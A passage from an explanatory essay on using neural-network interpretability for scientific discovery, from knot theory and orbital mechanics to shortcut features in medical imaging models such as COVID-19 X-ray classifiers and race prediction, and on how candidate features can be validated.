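*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, a companion paper by Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) with the full proofs, makes it possible to see why the bound fails. Suppose three strands of a knot run in the same direction and are given $q$ full twists. Up to a bounded error, the slope falls by $9q$ and the signature by $4q$, so the gap between the slope and twice the signature grows by about $q$. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists are added, so enough twists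 will break any bound of this form. Random knots seldom contain such long runs of twists, which is probably why the data had looked so convincing.

The theorem they proved instead is

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

The new term, $\text{inj}(K)$, is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. Heavy twisting creates such a loop, so the bound loosens where the first conjecture failed. The injectivity radius was also among the next inputs in the saliency ranking. The constant $c$ is at least 0.234, and the researchers think 0.3 may be enough.

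The network showed that a relationship probably existed and helped identify which measurements to look at. People chose the question and the list of measurements, invented the slope, made the conjecture, disproved it, and then proved the theorem. The proof builds a suitable surface with the knot as its edge and applies an older theorem about signatures. It doesn't use the network, so it would still hold if the saliency scores had been misleading.

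Davies and colleagues also studied a conjecture about 40 years old in the mathematics of symmetry. It holds that certain polynomials, each associated with a pair of permutations, can be calculated from the unlabelled graph that connects the pair. A network predicted the polynomials reasonably well. Saliency analysis highlighted parts of the graphs where one type of connection was unusually common, although the network's input did not include the types. Using this result, the mathematicians found a way to split each graph in two and a formula for the polynomial, which they proved for one particular split. They conjectured that the formula works for every split of this kind, which would prove the older conjecture. A computer check of about three million graphs found no exception.

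The method needs many examples that a computer can calculate, and a pattern visible in them. AI systems have since begun to settle open questions themselves. Halverson (2026) recounts in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that by May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Such a model writes out an argument that mathematicians can read, so nobody has to recover it from the model's internals.

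### Searching for a short formula

The knot researchers thought of the slope themselves, but symbolic regression automates that step. A program combines the inputs with constants and operations such as addition and division, tests how well each formula fits, and keeps changing the better ones. The program can fit formulas to measured data or to a network's outputs.

A long enough formula can fit almost anything, so the program also has to reward brevity. PySR, a widely used program, ranks formulas by how much accuracy each gains for its extra length:

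$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{decrease in error}}{\text{increase in complexity}}$$

Suppose a formula with 5 symbols has an error of 0.50, one with 9 symbols has 0.02, and one with 15 has 0.019. The score is the drop in error per added symbol, which is $0.48/4 = 0.12$ for the second formula and $0.001/6 \approx 0.0002$ for the third, so the program chooses the second.

The search is slow because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With ten symbols, there are a trillion strings of length 12. Splitting a network into small parts and finding a formula for one part at a time therefore helps. Halverson describes Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which are designed in a way that makes this easier. Each connection in them is an adjustable curve with a single input, which people can plot and often replace with a known function.

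### Gravity from the planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation in this way. They used NASA's records of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, and trained a network on 30 years of their motion. For every pair of bodies, one part of the network, $F$, turned their relative position into an interaction. The model then calculated each body's acceleration:

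$$a_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j \neq i} F(v_i, v_j, r_{ij})$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the displacement between bodies $i$ and $j$, and $v_i$ is an adjustable number for each body. Training set both $F$ and the $v_i$.

The team then ran symbolic regression on $F$ alone, using 500 examples. Of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best score was

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}$$

This is Newton's law. The vector $\vec{r}$ has length $r$, so the strength of the force falls with the square of the distance. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The numbers $v_i$ turned out to be estimates of the masses, with an average error of 9.1%. The error fell to 1.6% when the team replaced $F$ with the formula and fitted the masses again. The worst estimates were for bodies such as small moons, which barely pull on anything else in the data.

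The researchers had built in a good deal of physics. Dividing by $v_i$ applies Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass. They also made the two forces in each pair equal and opposite, which is the third law. The forces could depend only on relative positions. The team rotated the data at random so that no direction was special, and chose coordinates and units that made the problem easier. They still had to find how the force depends on distance and mass. That is a real result, but a much smaller one than discovering mechanics from the night sky. Lemos and colleagues say that the method worked only because of these assumptions.

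The same approach has produced at least one new formula. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes earlier work in which symbolic regression on parts of a network gave a formula for the concentration of dark matter based on the masses of nearby cosmic structures.

### Accurate orbits without a law of force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and built in almost no physics. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions.

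The transformer predicted the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Guessing that a planet hasn't moved already gives about 0.998, because planets move little between observations, but the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller.

The researchers then tested how the model generalises from little data. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities, determines what happens next. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. If the model had learned to rely on the state, each copy should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. The copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

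A second test asked about force directly. The team trained the model further on known forces, had it predict the strength of the force in new cases, and ran symbolic regression on the predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't contain the distance at all. For comparison, they made predictions with a simple method that looked up the most similar known states. Symbolic regression on those predictions recovered Newton's law all five times, so the test could find the law when the predictions followed it.

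Symbolic regression has to return some formula even when predictions follow no simple law, so the nested cosines don't show that the transformer had learned such a formula. The comparison method also had an easier task, since it received the true state and didn't have to work it out from the orbits. Even with these caveats, it is clear that the transformer could predict orbits almost perfectly without having anything like a law of gravity that it could apply to a new question.

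A similar test on the board game Othello suggests why. The models tracked enough of the board to determine which moves were legal, but often got the rest wrong. Training had rewarded them for predicting the next move, which didn't require tracking the whole board.

### Kepler instead of Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the model had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. A probe on the trained model could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and the model needs accurate coordinates to work out the planet's distance from the sun.

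Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits and gave the network ordinary continuous coordinates. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. Then they varied how many earlier positions it received.

| Positions the network could see | Probe for force ($R^2$) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
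| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's laws explain the first row. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to work out that pull. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve, as Kepler did.

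The network that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than two points. Choosing the most accurate model here would have meant choosing the one with the less fundamental law. That network had still learned some real physics, Kepler's ellipses, which someone who probed only for force could have missed.

An $R^2$ of 0.9 for force may be easy to reach, because in these data the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input.

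### The model or the world

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* against relying on interpretation for scientific discovery, and the transformer's failure is their starkest example. They write that interpretability research is "about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". A network learns whatever helps it predict. If that isn't the mechanism that produces the data, even a perfect account of the network won't reveal the mechanism.

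In a classic example from philosophy, you can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. An interpretability researcher could correctly report that a network relies on the shadow to predict the pole's height without learning why the pole is that tall. Posner and colleagues see the same problem in biology, where the internal circuits of single-cell models seem to reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes control others.

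They conclude that researchers can't count on extracting explanations after training and should design models to learn them. They propose models made of reusable mechanisms, each consisting of some variables and a rule for how those variables change. The orbit experiments partly support this. Lemos's network had such a structure, and its law was easy to extract. Liu's network learned about force only when the researchers restricted its input.

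But the knot network had no special structure, and interpreting it still led to a theorem. Posner and colleagues are right that a feature read out of a model is a fact about the model. It can still suggest a hypothesis about the world, which people can then test without the model or, in mathematics, prove.

### A helix in the nucleus

In some cases, a network's internal structure did match the world. In *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy that holds a nucleus together. They gave the networks only the numbers of protons and neutrons. The network learned a list of numbers to represent each neutron count, and when the researchers reduced these lists to their three main directions of variation, the points formed a helix.

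Parts of the helix correspond to known physics. Nuclei with "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 28, 50 and 82, are unusually stable because they have full shells, and these numbers appear as kinks or clusters along the helix. Nuclei with an even number of neutrons are more stable than those with an odd number, and this difference appears as a wobble. The helix's overall scale follows the largest term in a standard formula for binding energy. The researchers also trained a network on artificial data from established nuclear theory and found the same helix.

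The coil alone would be weak evidence, because this way of reducing data often turns smooth sequences into arcs and waves. The kinks and the match with theory are more convincing. However, physicists recognised the magic numbers because they already knew them. An earlier study, *NuCLR* (2023), found breaks at the magic numbers early in training, and they were clearest when the network also received the predictions of an older formula. That formula leaves out shells, so their effects probably stood out in what the network had left to learn. The study also reported a spiral at the end of training and called for more work to explain it.

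*Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States* (2026) reports a similar result from a sparse autoencoder, which found physical quantities inside networks that represent quantum states.

### Physics that the answer doesn't use

The most careful recent test is harder to read as evidence for either side. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that uses simulated flashes of light in IceCube, a detector buried in the Antarctic ice, to work out where a neutrino came from. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's last layer and checked each promising feature on new events, comparing events that were alike in other ways.

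A few features passed, including one that picked out bright events with little noise (AUC 0.91) and another, in an early layer, that tracked depth in the detector (AUC 0.986). The bright-event feature represents recognisable physics, but the network barely used it to predict direction. When the researchers removed it, the error in the predicted direction changed by only 0.034 degrees, about as much as when they removed unrelated features. Replacing the whole layer's activity with its average moved the prediction by 56.4 degrees.

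Bonnet-Guerrini's team could locate the direction the network depended on most and measure its effect, but couldn't connect it to any known physical quantity. In Gambhir and colleagues' terms, a model is interpretable if people can follow how it works, and explainable if they can also connect its workings to what scientists know.

The team then trained a second output on the same layer to estimate the error in each predicted direction. This output did depend on the bright-event feature. Among the 20% of events with the lowest estimated error, the typical error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when the researchers chose events by the best single detector measurement. The researchers had expected brightness and noise to matter for this task, and used it partly to check that their method could detect a feature in use. The layer was the same in both experiments, so whether the network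 "uses" the physics depends on which output is tested.

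## When is a feature that only the model uses an error?

The neutrino network contained recognisable physics that its main output barely used. The opposite case, where a model clearly uses a feature that no expert recognises, is harder to judge. The feature may be new knowledge, but it may also be an accident of data collection, a real property of the patients that has little to do with their disease, or something that another equally accurate model would not use.

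### Letters on an X-ray

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups often took the images of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly, so a network could score well by recognising where an image came from.

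DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way to see what it would rely on. Their 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. The network did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on new Spanish images and badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

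A drop like this can have causes other than a shortcut. For example, journals may print X-rays that show the disease unusually clearly, so the Spanish cases could have been harder. To check this, the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained. Simpler models had the same problem.

Next, the team made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

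The team also trained generative networks to turn negative images into positive-looking ones and back. Unlike morphing, this method isn't guided by the classifier's score, so it shows everything that separates the two sets of images, whether or not the classifier uses it. The networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed letters and altered the borders. The classifiers usually put the altered images in the other class, so they must have been using at least some of these differences.

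The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. In one pair of images, the team swapped the side markers and measured the change in the log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of COVID-19. The negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by

$$e^{13.85} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

Swapping the marker between the two images raised the negative image's score by enough to take a prediction from 0.1% to 99.9%. The positive image's log-odds fell by 5.63, dividing its odds by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The published probabilities imply that only four of them raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and that none lowered the positive image's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture also raised the score, because patients in the positive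 images tended to appear higher in the frame.

Medical images contain many other shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgeons' pen marks on skin, chest drains and the make of an MRI scanner. Earlier work by the same researchers found that networks for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans used signs of the patient's sex and race that people can't see in the images.

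Better data collection can prevent some of this. In *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each built to detect one shortcut. The networks could use sharpness and contrast to separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated.

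### Race in an X-ray

A shortcut like the side marker often fails at another hospital, but a feature can also work at every hospital without being a sign of disease. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays (including at hospitals that had supplied no training data), 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists had widely assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from such images.

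The team then tested the obvious explanations. If race shows up in an X-ray because of body build, for instance, body build alone should predict race fairly well.

| Information the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | up to 0.65 |
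| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 |
| Chest X-ray without its brightest parts, such as dense bone | 0.95–0.96 |

The team also could not find the cue in any one place. Networks could usually predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine could still predict it. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the network still predicted race well. Blurring reduced performance more, lowering the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

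These tests are less conclusive than they look in the table. Body-mass index is one crude number, and an image of the whole chest gives a network much more information about a person's build. Clipping the brightest pixels may also have left some bone in the picture. When the team trained a network on patients chosen so that diseases were equally common in each group, the AUC was only 0.75. Disease may matter more than the other results suggest, or the AUC may be lower only because this network had fewer images to learn from. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such factors could explain part of the result.

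Later studies have linked the cue more closely to how the images are made. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded all the anatomy, keeping only the number of pixels at each grey level, and some information about race remained. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes most of the ability to identify race to non-biological factors, and cites work by Lotter on differences in how hospitals take the images. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found the cue mainly outside the heart, in the fat under the skin and in image artefacts.

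The answer may depend on the kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound at new hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The race predictions seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients. For chest X-rays, the best current guess is that networks use a mixture of image acquisition and body tissue, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

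### Why a real signal can mislead

Information about race also appears in networks that weren't trained to identify it. An earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues' *Reading Race* (2021), put a probe on a network trained to detect disease and recovered race with an AUC of 0.86. A probe doesn't show that the network used race in its diagnoses. But a later study found that the networks best at predicting demographics also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups of patients, according to an MIT article that Everyday AI reposted. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some networks use demographic information in their diagnoses.

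Suppose a researcher extracts this cue from a disease detector without knowing what it is. It would look like a new sign of disease in the lungs, because no radiologist has described it and it predicts the diagnosis, even in other cities. But the cue mostly sorts patients by race, and it predicts the diagnosis because racial groups differ in income and access to doctors, and therefore in how often they have certain diseases.

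Cancer models can make a similar mistake even when they use only biological features. Some networks predict from a slide of a tumour whether it has a mutation in the gene BRAF, or whether it has MSI, a condition in which faulty DNA repair leaves many small errors in repeated stretches of DNA. In some cancers, the two often occur together, so a network may detect one and use it to predict the other. The ASCO Post's *Research suggests AI pathology models may take unreliable shortcuts* describes a study that warns about this. Such a network can have a high AUC overall and still be dangerous, because the two need different treatments. Testing it only on tumours that have just one of the two would reveal the problem.

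### Equally good models with different features

A feature may also reflect one trained model more than the subject. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In his example, a researcher wants to find the best five of 30 variables for predicting something. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest, though each suggests a different account of which variables matter.

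Two variables are enough to see how it happens. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are the levels of two proteins in the blood, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. The severity of a disease is their average plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each model predicts severity as

$$f_w = wA + (1-w)B$$

and its mean squared error works out to

$$E(w) = 1 + 0.2\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

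Here a model's reliance on $A$ is its error with $A$ shuffled divided by its original error, which is permutation importance written as a ratio. A reliance of 1 means that the model doesn't use $A$.

| Model | Error | Error with $A$ shuffled | Reliance on $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $B$ ($w = 0$) | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| Both equally ($w = 0.5$) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Only $A$ ($w = 1$) | 1.05 | 2.95 | 2.8 |

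The first and last models have exactly the same accuracy but share no features. The middle model is more accurate, but the difference would be hard to detect with 100 test patients. A team that trained only one of these models could announce that protein $A$ is the key to the disease, while another team with the same data could announce that it is protein $B$.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a remedy in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). Instead of reporting how much one model relies on a feature, researchers report the lowest and highest reliance among all the good models:

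1. Choose a class of models, such as all weighted averages of $A$ and $B$.
2. Find the lowest error in the class.
3. Keep every model whose error is within a chosen distance of it.
4. Report the smallest and largest reliance among the models kept.

With a tolerance of 0.05, every $w$ from 0 to 1 qualifies, so reliance on $A$ ranges from 1.0 to 2.8. Some good models rely heavily on $A$ and others don't rely on it at all. But if the researcher shuffles $A$ and $B$ together, the range is only 2.8 to 2.9. Every good model relies on the pair, but the researcher can't tell from the data which of the two matters. This is a weaker but much safer claim than "protein $A$ drives the disease".

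The range depends on the class of models and the tolerance, both of which people choose. Nobody can examine every good neural network, so the practical substitute for large models is to train several and compare them. The physicists did this with their jet classifier, whose ninth feature changed with every run. DeGrave told Physics World that randomness in training means one set of published instructions can produce many different models, so the team audited hundreds.

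Agreement between models doesn't show that a feature is valid. If every positive X-ray in the data has the same style of side marker, every good model may rely on that style.

### Why experts can't settle it by looking

Asking specialists whether a feature makes sense catches some errors, but specialists also reject real features. Any radiologist would reject the letter in the corner, but most would also have dismissed the idea of reading race from an X-ray. Similarly, eye doctors had no idea that a photograph of the retina showed a patient's sex.

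Experts can also accept explanations that are false. The COVID-19 saliency maps highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. A doctor could easily explain this, since the disease makes it hard to breathe deeply and can affect the heart. DeGrave and colleagues think it more likely that the two sources had positioned their patients differently. A model can be biased even when its heat maps highlight the right place. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a network by Bassi and Attux that relied on lung regions radiologists also considered important, but its results still showed signs of bias from the choice of data.

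An experiment in *JAMA* suggests that explanations do little to protect doctors from a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw heat maps of what the model had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. The heat maps gave the clinicians a chance to notice the bias, although they were judging written cases in an online survey rather than searching for new biology.

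So an expert's opinion is most useful for suggesting what to test, for example that a feature could reflect the way the patient was standing. An expert's view that the feature looks plausible adds little.

### New sites

Testing the feature on people from somewhere else is the weakest of the useful tests. It rules out coincidences specific to one place, and many models fail it. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a systematic review from September 2026, compares models' scores where they were developed with their scores elsewhere. The AUC of one voice-based model fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and that of a model based on molecules in body fluids fell from 0.83 to 0.72. A model based on handwriting and movement fell from about 82% accuracy to between 38 and 65% when researchers tested it on a language that was not in its training data. Other models stayed accurate, including a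 brain-scan model that scored 96.4% where it was developed and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India.

The test only counts if nobody adjusts the model after seeing the new results. *The metastatic spectrum in functional and non-functional NENs*, a 2026 review of certain hormone-related tumours, therefore recommends fixing a biomarker's definition before testing it elsewhere. Averages can also hide failures. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT says in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the model with the best average can be the worst for 6 to 75% of the data in a new setting.

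Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave's team found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex there, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. The team concluded that even the half of the performance that remained in Spain was partly due to shortcuts. The race cue would pass this test almost perfectly. Goodfire's length classifier has passed it once, with 25 people, and the heart-trace network has passed versions of it in two countries.

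### Control outcomes

A stricter test is to check what else the feature predicts. If slurring in a heart trace reflects a risk of dangerous rhythms, it should predict deaths from those rhythms better than deaths from other causes. Obermeyer's team ran this check on its whole network and found that it did little better than guessing at predicting cardiac arrests that had not begun with an abnormal rhythm. The team did not run the check on the slurring alone.

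Researchers can also check whether the feature predicts things it shouldn't, such as the hospital, the scanner, the date of the sample or the patient's race. If it does, they can compare patients who are alike in that respect. In the BRAF example, this means looking only at tumours without MSI. The method can rule out only the alternatives that someone has thought of and recorded. After more than a dozen experiments, Gichoya's team still didn't know what its networks were relying on.

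### Interventions

A researcher can test whether a model relies on a feature by changing that feature and leaving the rest alone, without listing every alternative. Swapping the letters on an X-ray showed that the network relied on them. Radiologists could tell that this was an error because they know where the letters come from. The same kind of edit on an unfamiliar feature would show that the model uses it, but not whether the feature has anything to do with the disease.

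To learn about the disease, someone has to change the patient, the sample or the cell. For the Alzheimer's classifier, a laboratory could split each person's blood into two tubes, process one immediately and leave the other standing for several hours. If the delay shifted the pattern of fragment lengths by as much as the difference between patients and healthy people, poor handling could explain the result. If the pattern hardly changed, that explanation would be much less likely. The test would require no drug and far fewer people than another comparison of patients and controls.

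### A mechanism

The strongest evidence is a mechanism confirmed in the laboratory, because it explains why the feature should appear and predicts results that don't depend on the model. The antibiotics from Wong and Collins's project came closest, since they killed bacteria in dishes and in mice and the team had evidence of how they worked. The heart-trace team has proposed a mechanism, scattered scarring, but has no biopsies to confirm it.

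Doctors don't always need a biological explanation for a feature before they use it. *Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis*, a 2026 article on blood-protein tests, separates four questions that can be answered in whatever order suits the case: whether a measurement is reliable, whether its biological interpretation is right, whether it predicts the condition, and whether using it helps patients. A feature could reliably identify people who need treatment long before anyone knows why. But someone who wants to learn biology from a model needs the interpretation to be right, however well the feature predicts.

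### How many candidates pass

Most candidates are never put through even the weakest test, a check on outside data. Saram Consulting's *Two of Eighty-Six* (2026) summarises a 2025 review in *npj Digital Medicine* of AI models that look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in digital data. Of the 86 models the review examined closely, only two had been tested on outside data. The 21 Alzheimer's models with a reported AUC averaged 0.887, but that is little evidence of how they would perform elsewhere. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026), which covers models that came with explanations, similarly reports that only two of 61 studies used data from another institution.

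Just as few AI tools reach the later stages. *Biomarkers in axial spondyloarthritis diagnosis* (2026) reports that under 5% of AI radiology devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration have undergone prospective testing, meaning tests planned in advance on new patients. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) reports that only a limited number of AI-derived biomarkers have both received official authorisation and entered routine use.

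These figures mostly count studies that ran a test, so they don't give the share of features that are real. A feature that nobody has checked may still be sound. The closest figure to a success rate comes from an older review by Glaab and colleagues (2021) of tests based on large sets of molecular measurements, such as the activity of many genes. According to Saram Consulting, the review's 352 articles led to 13 tests approved or cleared for clinical use, and 78% of the studies had checked their results only on their own data. Dividing 13 by 352 gives a rate under 4%, but several articles can concern the same test and many never aimed to produce one, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

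Glaab's team also found that the successful tests had enough patients for both development and external testing, and tended to draw on known biology. Features that no expert can connect to known biology start without that second advantage.
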